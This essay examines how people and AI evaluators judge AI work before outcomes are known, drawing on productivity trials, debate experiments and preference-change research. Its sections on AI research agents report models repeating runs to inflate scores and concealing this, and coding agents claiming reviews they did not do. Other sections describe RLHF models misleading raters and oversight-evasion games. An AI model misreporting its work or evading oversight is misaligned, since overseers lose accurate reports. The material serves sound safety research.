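Finishing the work does not always correct a mistaken judgement. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks they completed, a random draw with even odds decided whether they could use AI.

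Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning specialists predicted 38 per cent.

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they did each task only once, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. After completing an average of 15 tasks each, they changed their estimate of AI's effect on their completion times by only four percentage points. The men who remembered their Cambridge-Somerville counsellors fondly likewise never saw how their lives would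 have gone without the counselling.

Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI slows programmers down in general. The programmers they studied knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR (2025) later called it a much more robust lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI".

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less, though both margins of error include zero. METR thinks AI probably was making programmers faster by early 2026, and by more than it estimated. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those METR surveyed had held back tasks for the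 same reason. METR therefore calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much things had changed.

This difficulty could affect many other kinds of work. Once people depend on AI, researchers may struggle to find anyone willing to work without it, which would rule out the comparison that exposed the programmers' mistake. Researchers could instead ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubted that the gain was that large, and the programmers' mistake in its first trial supports that doubt.

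Researchers can also compare two AI systems. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used one of two models to try to make a program run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This suggests that the tools are improving quickly, but the comparison does not measure how well the same people would have done alone.

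### Training on approval

Early judgements might get worse if, as Wentworth argued, RLHF makes an AI's remaining faults harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, raters approved the models' work more often, although it was barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one experiment with passages, and from 30 to 48 per cent for programs. The trained models sometimes supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, or wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests raters ran.

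These results now look doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive is a good reason to be wary of polished work, but the 2024 figures are not a sound basis for estimating how often a careful reader will be fooled.

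### Research by AI agents in 2026

In two studies from 2026, researchers gave much more capable AI systems a whole research project instead of a single question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and further money for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

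The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors, all specialists who knew the set-up in detail, predicted what would happen. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which did not happen.

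The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Expert reviews can also vary a lot. Kirgis and colleagues mention an experiment in which two committees at a major AI conference reviewed the same papers and disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. But both graders were confident, and AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults. A repeat of one project with a different model also went wrong in much the same ways.

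These agents were fairly honest about their work. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. One agent submitted its final draft with a review that rated it a "Weak Reject", so someone who read as far as the review would have known there was a problem.

The agents in the other study disclosed less. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not help.

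Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their logs show they recognised that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a reader could have checked every sentence and still been misled.

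It is hard to say why Epoch AI's models were less candid than the agents in the other study. They had a score to beat, which may have made them more likely to inflate their results, but the two studies also differed in many other ways.

AI agents also give misleading reports on work other than research projects. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked twelve AI agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Agents that overstated how much they had reviewed missed nearly twice as many planted defects as those that opened every file. The researchers identified the misleading reports by comparing them with logs of what the agents had done, which takes far less work than reviewing the files again.

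### What it cost to find the errors

One could conclude from these studies that no judgement of AI work can be trusted until the results are known. Experts overrated the AI's proposals, programmers misjudged their own speed, and agents gave misleading accounts of what they had achieved.

But somebody found the error in each case, often at a modest price. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for each idea before computing costs and reviews. In its first trial, METR paid $150 an hour for roughly 500 hours of work, or about $75,000. A company about to spend millions on a proposal, or on AI tools for all its programmers, could easily afford a similar test. AI might also help with the checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that AI verifiers now catch nearly all the errors in one set of test papers on public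 policy.

I find the second reading convincing for work of this kind, but the studies cover unusually favourable cases. Researchers can measure the gap between early and late judgements only when the late ones arrive before the study ends. The ideas took about a hundred hours to test, and the programmers' tasks averaged two hours each. Kirgis and colleagues also had graders who had spent months on the same questions. The council can't hire a grader like that, because nobody has spent ten years running the city's schools under the AI's plan. These studies don't show whether the errors in judging such a plan would be larger or smaller than the ones they measured.

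If people overrate the effectiveness of AI proposals by about 1.9 points out of 10, the council could subtract 1.9 points from its rating of every AI proposal. That would correct the average if people overrate school plans by as much as they overrate prompting ideas, which is a lot to assume. It would not help the council choose between two AI plans, because their order would stay the same, and Si and colleagues found that the order was also unreliable.

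### A fixed goal

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the goal, such as an effective prompting method, a publishable paper or a shorter working time, and then checked how well people had judged whether the AI achieved it. The excitement ratings that Si and colleagues collected may come closest to measuring whether a result was worth having. Reviewers became less excited about the AI's ideas once they saw the experiments, but they were still judging them as contributions to research on prompting. Nobody asked them whether that research was worth doing.

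METR's first trial measured how long tasks took, which can leave out other things programmers want. Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, even though it took more time. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether this helped to explain the slowdown. If those programmers would gladly spend an extra twenty minutes to make their work easier, AI may have given them something they wanted, even though it counted as a failure in the trial. In the second trial, some programmers said they took on different kinds of tasks when they had AI, so their idea of what was worth doing may have been changing too. Timing more tasks would give a more precise estimate of the time gained or lost, but the programmers would still have to decide how much that time mattered to them.

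## AI evaluators when the goal is settled

The council's problem is simpler if the councillors have already agreed that they want higher test scores, with or without orchestras. They still have to accept or reject the plan years before the scores arrive. An AI evaluator, meaning an AI system that judges another AI's work or helps a person judge it, might help them decide. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they hope the methods will keep working when the AI under review knows more than the people reviewing it.

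The simplest method is critique, in which a second AI lists the plan's faults and the councillors check the list. The AI might point out that the budget pays for 40 mathematics tutors while the timetable needs 60. A councillor could take a week to find that mismatch in a 300-page plan, but only a few minutes to confirm it. AI critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though they have also invented some, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The paper also cites a finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are better critics.

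Another method is to divide the judgement into parts that are easier to check. The plan will raise scores only if the city can hire the teachers, pupils turn up for the longer day, the extra hours improve their reading, and the improvement shows up in the tests. Different people or AI systems could check each of these. If each is 90 per cent likely and they are independent, the plan has about a 66 per cent chance of working (0.9⁴). But if all four depend mostly on hiring good teachers, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance could be close to 90 per cent. Whoever combines the parts therefore has to understand how they are connected.

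### A debate about the school plan

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They expected the honest side to have an advantage, because telling a convincing lie should be harder than exposing one.

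Two AIs might debate whether the plan will raise reading scores within three years, with a councillor who used to run a bakery as the judge. The first AI argues that it will because a neighbouring city lengthened its school day in the same way and its scores rose by eight points. The second AI replies that the neighbouring city switched to an easier test that year. The first AI concedes this but says scores also rose by five points in the schools that kept the old test. The second AI answers that only three schools kept it, and their scores were already rising by five points a year before the day got longer.

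The councillor began with a question about the next three years. She now has one about the past, and she can settle it in an afternoon by looking up the three schools' earlier scores, even though she is still not an expert on schools. If the second AI is right about those scores, the first AI has lost its best evidence, and she should be less confident in the plan.

She still doesn't know that the plan will fail. The second AI's job was to argue against it, so it would have looked for objections even if the plan were excellent. Both sides can also use only existing evidence, none of which comes from this city's children following this plan.

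### The medieval lord's two advisers

Unlike the baker, the medieval lord in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* cannot check the claim that matters most. He watches an enemy make gunpowder, and Wentworth gives him two AI advisers. One tells him that the powder will explode. The other tells him that the strange ceremony lets the enemy see distant places, perhaps to look for holes in his defences. Wentworth thinks a debate between the advisers would not help, because the lord would need far more background knowledge to judge their arguments. The honest adviser can explain the chemistry, but the lord may find it no more sensible than an explanation of magical sight.

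This seems too pessimistic if the honest adviser can think of a test that the lord understands. It could suggest that a spy steal a pinch of the finished powder and touch it with a long burning stick. The other adviser would have to say beforehand what would happen, and the lord could see a flash without knowing any chemistry. Using a stolen pinch also largely avoids Wentworth's concern that the lord would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he can't trust. But the debate then helps him only because there is a quick, easy test. A dispute about reading scores seven years from now may depend on something nobody can test in time.

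Wentworth makes a more general version of this point in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He expects that when someone hands intellectual work to an expert, the main bottleneck will be the client's ignorance. For instance, the expert may produce something that looks right to the client and hide its problems. Yet people routinely hire accountants and surgeons without being able to do the work themselves, and it often goes well. Experiments could partly answer how much AI evaluators can help an ignorant client.

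### Experiments with debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

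People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two answers, and they did slightly worse afterwards. The researchers also used AI systems as judges:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |
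| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final result is only a little better than guessing: 92 coin tosses would give at least 53 heads about 9 per cent of the time.

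The comparison with a single adviser also overstates debate's advantage. The researchers had the adviser argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so a persuasive adviser would have misled people about as often as it helped them. A real adviser might argue for the true statement more often. Elasky and colleagues raise this objection to some earlier studies.

Combining several people's separate votes worked better than relying on one person, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, Gemma got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that could be due to chance. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less to add.

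Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had weaker AI models judge whether a stronger AI had correctly solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. Some judges saw only the stronger AI's defense of its answer, while others also saw arguments from a critic, which could agree with the answer. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers, which is the most serious kind of mistake for a council.

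The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge working alone had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 16 to 31 per cent, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. This judge could have checked the critic's claims, unlike the lord, who had to treat his advisers' claims as testimony. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

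A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, so the council might get most of the value of a debate from one good critic. But the baker learned about the three schools only because the two sides kept answering each other, and a dispute about a ten-year plan may need more of that exchange than one about a computer program.

An overseer can fail when the AI it oversees is much more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had AI systems play games in which one side tried to escape or mislead the other's oversight. It then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an AI rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, a gap at which the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. The overseer could work through a chain of intermediate AI systems if that helped. Its estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in debate,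 where guessing would give 50, and between 9 and 14 per cent in three other games, including one about finding malicious code. The estimates fell further as the gap grew.

More capable judges did better at debate, though, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. This is encouraging for debate, at least within the range of models tested. The two studies are also compatible if a judge needs a critic with more knowledge than it has, but not so much more that the judge can't follow the argument. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best in this middle range.

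All these researchers could score the judges because they already had the answers. A program passes or fails its tests, and a puzzle has a solution. But nobody could score the baker's verdict on the school plan until the children had taken their tests.

### Why some researchers expect evaluation to work

Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He thinks people need an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, and that they do not have to check a superintelligence's work directly. They could understand the AI's research because it would be in their own field, and the AI could then work out how to align more capable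 systems.

When quality is hard to judge, Leike suggests letting AI systems try many ideas, filtering the findings, and repeating the most interesting experiments several times. He concedes that "we haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult tasks without clear standards of success, although his team worked on them for much of 2025. The council's task is harder than his because councillors are rarely experts on schools and can't carry out a ten-year plan several times before deciding whether to adopt it.

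In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. He is fairly optimistic about work that people can test by experiment or check with formal methods such as mathematics, because science has a good record of judging such work. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where people have to reach a view by thinking and arguing, without seeing the answer.

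Carlsmith's categories depend on what people can check when they need to judge. The city will eventually find out whether the school plan raises scores, but the council has to vote this spring. At that point, judging the plan is much closer to conceptual research than to an experiment.

Carlsmith expects progress on the first kind of work to help with the second, because AI could run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods. Physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent results in the field with help from an AI that had never seen those results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed them could find them with an AI's help. He doubts that these evaluation methods can extend people's abilities indefinitely. He thinks a huge team of casual online workers would struggle to evaluate new work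 in string theory, even if they could divide it into parts and listen to debates.

The council could borrow his approach by collecting 40 old school plans from other cities, hiding the results from the councillors and the AI systems, and checking how often a debate led to the right verdict. This would test the method on real plans without a ten-year wait. However, people wrote the old plans, and an AI's plan may go wrong in different ways.

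### Mistakes that reviewers miss and evaluators share

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, one of the inventors of debate, think this difference could be serious. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety research even if none is trying to deceive anyone. Like Wentworth, they expect training on human approval to leave behind the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. For example, an AI might put the word "scheming" in the name of a file used to test another AI for scheming, and so reveal to that AI that it is being tested.

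If this argument is right, a councillor learns less from finding no errors in an AI's plan than from finding none in a human consultant's plan that she read equally carefully. But the argument is mostly a prediction rather than a measured result. The 2024 experiments that seemed to show RLHF making errors harder to catch had serious bugs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that AI systems with similar training will make similar mistakes. Suppose the plan has a fatal flaw, and each of three AI evaluators has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance is still 10 per cent, and the council gains nothing from the second and third evaluators.

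Carro and colleagues found some evidence that variety among AI judges helps. They gave the judges opposing beliefs and had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. Still, the council would be wise to choose evaluators from different developers, even though those developers probably train on much of the same text.

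Dividing the work into parts may not remove difficult judgements either. The baker could look up three schools' scores, but somebody would still have to decide whether the neighbouring city is similar enough for its experience to count. Bowkis and colleagues think division is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

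Leike's remedies work best where people can run the experiment again. Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger argument for a plan whose results are years away, because an AI asked to redo its analysis may just repeat the same mistake.

### What the council can check before the scores arrive

AI evaluators can restore a useful part of the delivery check. Before the vote, they can find sums that don't add up, studies that the plan misreports, and claims about other cities that the councillors can look up. Once the plan is under way, they can read hiring records and timetables every month. If the city has found only half of its tutors by Christmas, the council can learn that something is wrong without waiting three years for the scores.

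These checks show whether the plan is well made and whether the schools are following it, but not whether it will raise scores. How much an evaluator's verdict on that should count depends on how often such verdicts are right. The figures below assume that the council starts out 70 per cent confident that the plan will raise scores, and that the verdict is equally reliable for good plans and bad ones.

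| How often the verdict is right | Confidence after a favourable verdict |
|---|---|
| 57.6%, like individuals who read a debate in Carro and colleagues' study | about 76% |
| 65.3%, like the weighted votes in the same study | about 81% |
| 90% | about 95% |

The council could reasonably act on the advice of an evaluator in the last row without waiting for the scores. But it can't tell from a persuasive debate which row its evaluator is in. To find out, it needs a record of how the same method has done on similar plans whose results are already known.

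## AI evaluators when the person's own goal is unsettled

Even an evaluator that never makes mistakes can't determine which of two plans is better until somebody decides what "better" means. Suppose the councillors have begun to doubt that test scores are all they want. They would also like pupils to feel they belong at school, but they haven't agreed how much this matters. The AI drafts two plans, and the evaluator rates them out of 10. Plan A gets 8 for test results and 3 for belonging, while Plan B gets 5 and 7.

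| Weight on test results | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.5 | 5.6 | A |
| 57% | 5.9 | 5.9 | Neither |
| 40% | 5.0 | 6.2 | B |

If *w* is the weight on test results, plan A's total is 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*. Plan B's is 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 2*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 4/7, about 57 per cent, and plan A's is higher only when *w* is above that.

Better information about the plans can move the tipping point. For example, if plan A deserved 4 for belonging, the totals would be equal at a weight of 50 per cent. But the councillors can't learn from ratings of the plans, however accurate, whether their own weight is 45 or 65 per cent.

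### Borrowing the experts' standard

Researchers who test AI evaluators have a similar problem when no answer key exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

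At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and his co-authors wanted cases where experts agree, because otherwise the right answer is unclear. They therefore kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Researchers from outside that discussion agreed with the confident researcher an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and the others were close to chance.

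The filter made the benchmark a poor test of what the council needs, although some disputes remained: the outside researchers mostly favoured the other proposal in 16 of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues also used an AI to sort 129 of the researchers' disagreements by their main cause. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work, which more careful reading could fix. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, which experiments might settle. In 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease, or combined them differently. For example, one researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, while her partner found it unoriginal. They talked it over and agreed to differ, and carrying out the proposal would not settle how much originality should count.

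An AI that scored well on TASTE could stand in for a confident expert, which would save researchers a lot of time. The benchmark does not test whether an AI can recognise that two experts want different things. It also can't reveal a mistake in the experts' shared taste, because an AI that copied the mistake would get full marks. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers never found out whether they would have been happy with the results.

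### Judging by the original instruction

An evaluator could judge both plans by the councillors' instruction, "raise test scores", and ignore their second thoughts. Test results then get all the weight, and plan A wins 8 to 5.

There is a good case for doing this, because the councillors, unlike the AI, were elected. A parent who dislikes the instruction can read it, knows who wrote it, and can campaign against them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for having models follow instructions that some people dislike. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

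The evaluator preserves any mistake in the instruction. It could find every error in plan A's budget and still recommend the plan to a council that will regret choosing it. The mistake may also become harder to correct. *How to specify an alignment target* describes a developer that chooses new values for each model it trains, until one model is too capable for the developer's training methods to change. The last set of values then stays in place, although nobody decided to make it permanent.

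AI evaluators may also stick to an instruction more closely than people want. In TASTE, the models dwelt on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the guidelines told judges not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models agreed with the experts 17 percentage points more often on pairs of proposals written for the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a council that asks an evaluator to look beyond "raise test scores" should probably check that the evaluator has done so.

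### Inferring what the council would want

The evaluator could instead judge the plans by what the councillors would want if they thought it through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed an ambitious version of this idea called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, a superintelligent AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly.

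*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) suggests a more practical option, a personal AI that learns to emulate one user's values, partly by asking questions, so that it can extend what she does without replacing her. After years of reading a councillor's letters, such an AI might correctly guess that she would hate to see the orchestras close. Inferring what someone would want looks most attractive in cases like this, where one missing fact would change her mind at once.

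The evaluator's task gets harder when her answer depends on how she reflects. Suppose she would give test results a 60 per cent weight if she heard from employers first, and 50 per cent if she heard from unhappy pupils first. Plan A wins by 6.0 to 5.8 in the first case, and plan B wins by 6.0 to 5.5 in the second. To say which answer is really hers, the evaluator needs a theory of good reflection that specifies how long she should think, whom she should hear and in what order. The evaluator can't use results to check whether the theory is right, because she will live with one plan at most and will never become the perfectly informed person whose opinion the evaluator claims to know.

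Jan Leike has suggested recording small, randomly chosen groups of citizens as they discuss questions of value with help from experts and AI, then training a model to simulate such discussions on new questions. Developers could partly test this method by holding back some of the real discussions and measuring how often the simulation reached the same conclusion. This would be a useful check on whether the model predicts what people decide after talking, but it would not show whether the same people would stand by a decision, such as a choice of schools, after living with it for ten years. Developers could add new discussions as people's views change, so real citizens would keep some influence.

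### Handing the choice back

Third, the evaluator could tell the councillors that plan A is better if test results deserve more than 57 per cent of the weight, and leave that judgement to them. They don't need to know their exact weights. If they would all give test results between 60 and 80 per cent, they can choose plan A. If some would give more than 57 per cent and others less, they at least know that they disagree about how much test results matter.

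Councillors may still need a rule for combining their views. Suppose three of them give test results weights of 40, 50 and 90 per cent. The first two prefer plan B, so it wins a vote, but the average weight is 60 per cent, which favours plan A. Parents and pupils might choose other weights. LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that nobody can say whether an AI is aligned without saying for whom and by what standard. He concludes that institutions have to keep negotiating such conflicts because engineers can't settle them through design alone.

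The main difficulty with handing the choice back to the councillors is that they may have no weight to report until the evaluator asks for one, and how it asks may influence their answer. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, though the numbers were equivalent. People's stated preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The evaluator also decides what to include. A table with columns only for test results and belonging gives music no weight, and a table with ten columns has no single tipping point.

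The councillors may also just ask the AI which plan it would choose. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat AI as an authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. This use of AI became more common between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from public collections. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, many of whom had not realised how much they used AI this way and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. Councillors deciding on schools might be more careful, since they have to defend their choices in public. But a council that makes 50 decisions a year could easily fall into the habit, which would leave the AI setting the weights.

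### When the AI changes what the principal wants

An evaluator that talks to the councillors for years may change how they weigh their goals, even if no one intends it to. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, distinguishes persuading people from helping them find the truth, as Christiano does. Persuasion is easier to measure, so training could make AI systems much better at persuading people than at helping them think.

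A 2025 experiment gives some support to this worry. Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. However, the experiment was about factual claims, where researchers can count errors, and they can't do that for the weight a councillor gives to belonging.

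In 2024, Micah Carroll and his colleagues published a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change a person's preferences as well as the world. Suppose the councillors choosing between plans A and B start with a 50 per cent weight on test results, so they prefer plan B by 6.0 to 5.5. Suppose also that developers reward the evaluator for how satisfied the council is at the end. The evaluator would earn 6.0 by recommending plan B, but 6.5 by recommending plan A and talking up test results until the councillors gave them a 70 per cent weight. In the second case, the councillors would sincerely say in a survey that they were satisfied and had chosen well.

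Changing the date of the survey would not solve this, because someone would still have to decide which preferences should count. As Kanwal and Tran explain, Carroll and his colleagues showed that familiar training methods already favour the preferences people have at particular times. Learning from demonstrations favours early preferences, while RLHF favours the ones people report after interacting with the AI.

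Carroll and his colleagues considered a cautious rule that avoids this choice. The AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose the present schools rate 4 for test results and 6 for belonging, and the council's weight on test results could end up anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. Plan B scores higher than the present schools across that range, so the rule allows it. Plan A fails because at 40 per cent it scores 5.0, below the present schools' 5.2. If plan A were the only option, the council would have to keep the present schools, even though plan A is better at any weight above 43 per cent. Kanwal and Tran expect that in practice the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

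### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran's own proposal, constructive alignment, starts from the view that AI will inevitably influence what people want, and that developers should control how. They would have an AI try to improve people's lives within five limits:

- It should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper values.
- People should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
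- It should not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The limit on change applies to the gap between what people want with the AI and what they would have wanted without it. Suppose the councillors' weight on test results would have stayed at 50 per cent without the AI, but with it rises to 55, 60, 65 and 70 per cent over four years. The gaps are 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, which add up to 50. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the gap at any one time and the total. With caps of 15 and 40 points, the AI would break both in the fourth year.

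However, nobody can observe what these councillors would have wanted without the AI, and a randomised trial would show only the AI's average influence on councils. A cap also treats good and bad influence alike. It counts a 20-point shift the same whether a councillor met miserable nine-year-olds or a chatbot wore her down. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that limiting change can protect preferences that ought to change, such as those involving addiction or discrimination. They accept that someone must still say which changes "should count as improvements".

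The limit on false beliefs seems the easiest to apply, at least where there is good evidence. Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about their education rested partly on false beliefs, and that correcting those beliefs changed the preferences. A councillor might give test results a high weight because she thinks high-scoring pupils nearly always find good jobs. If an AI showed her evidence that many don't, and she lowered the weight, it would have helped her revise her goal without choosing one for her.

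### The Habermas Machine

There is also direct evidence that AI can help groups form a view. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trials of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a social or political question. The AI drafted several statements that it predicted the group would endorse, and the members ranked them. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it.

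The trials involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The revised statements also took account of the minority's objections. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the make-up of the British population.

This is a modest preference over human mediators, but an AI can work with thousands of groups at once. The council might use such a system to find that every member could accept any plan that raised scores without letting belonging fall below 5. That would rule out plan A without anyone having to name a weight. The members could also see every draft and object to it, which gives them some protection against an AI steering them.

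But the Habermas Machine looks for statements that people will endorse, and a group can endorse a mistake. Participants formed their views by reading and writing, before living with any policy they supported. Other evidence on discussion is mixed. In TASTE, talking in pairs raised agreement between researchers' strongly confident judgements and those of outsiders from 59 to 68 per cent, but agreement across all their judgements fell from 53 to 49 per cent. A better test for the council would be to find groups whose city had adopted the policy they agreed on, and ask them a few years later whether they still wanted it.

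### What developers tell their models to do

The two best-known public rulebooks for AI behaviour both favour helping people decide for themselves. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2026 version, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI does not want a model that follows instructions only literally, because this fails in cases that users did not anticipate, or one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, and raise the point if it seems useful, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

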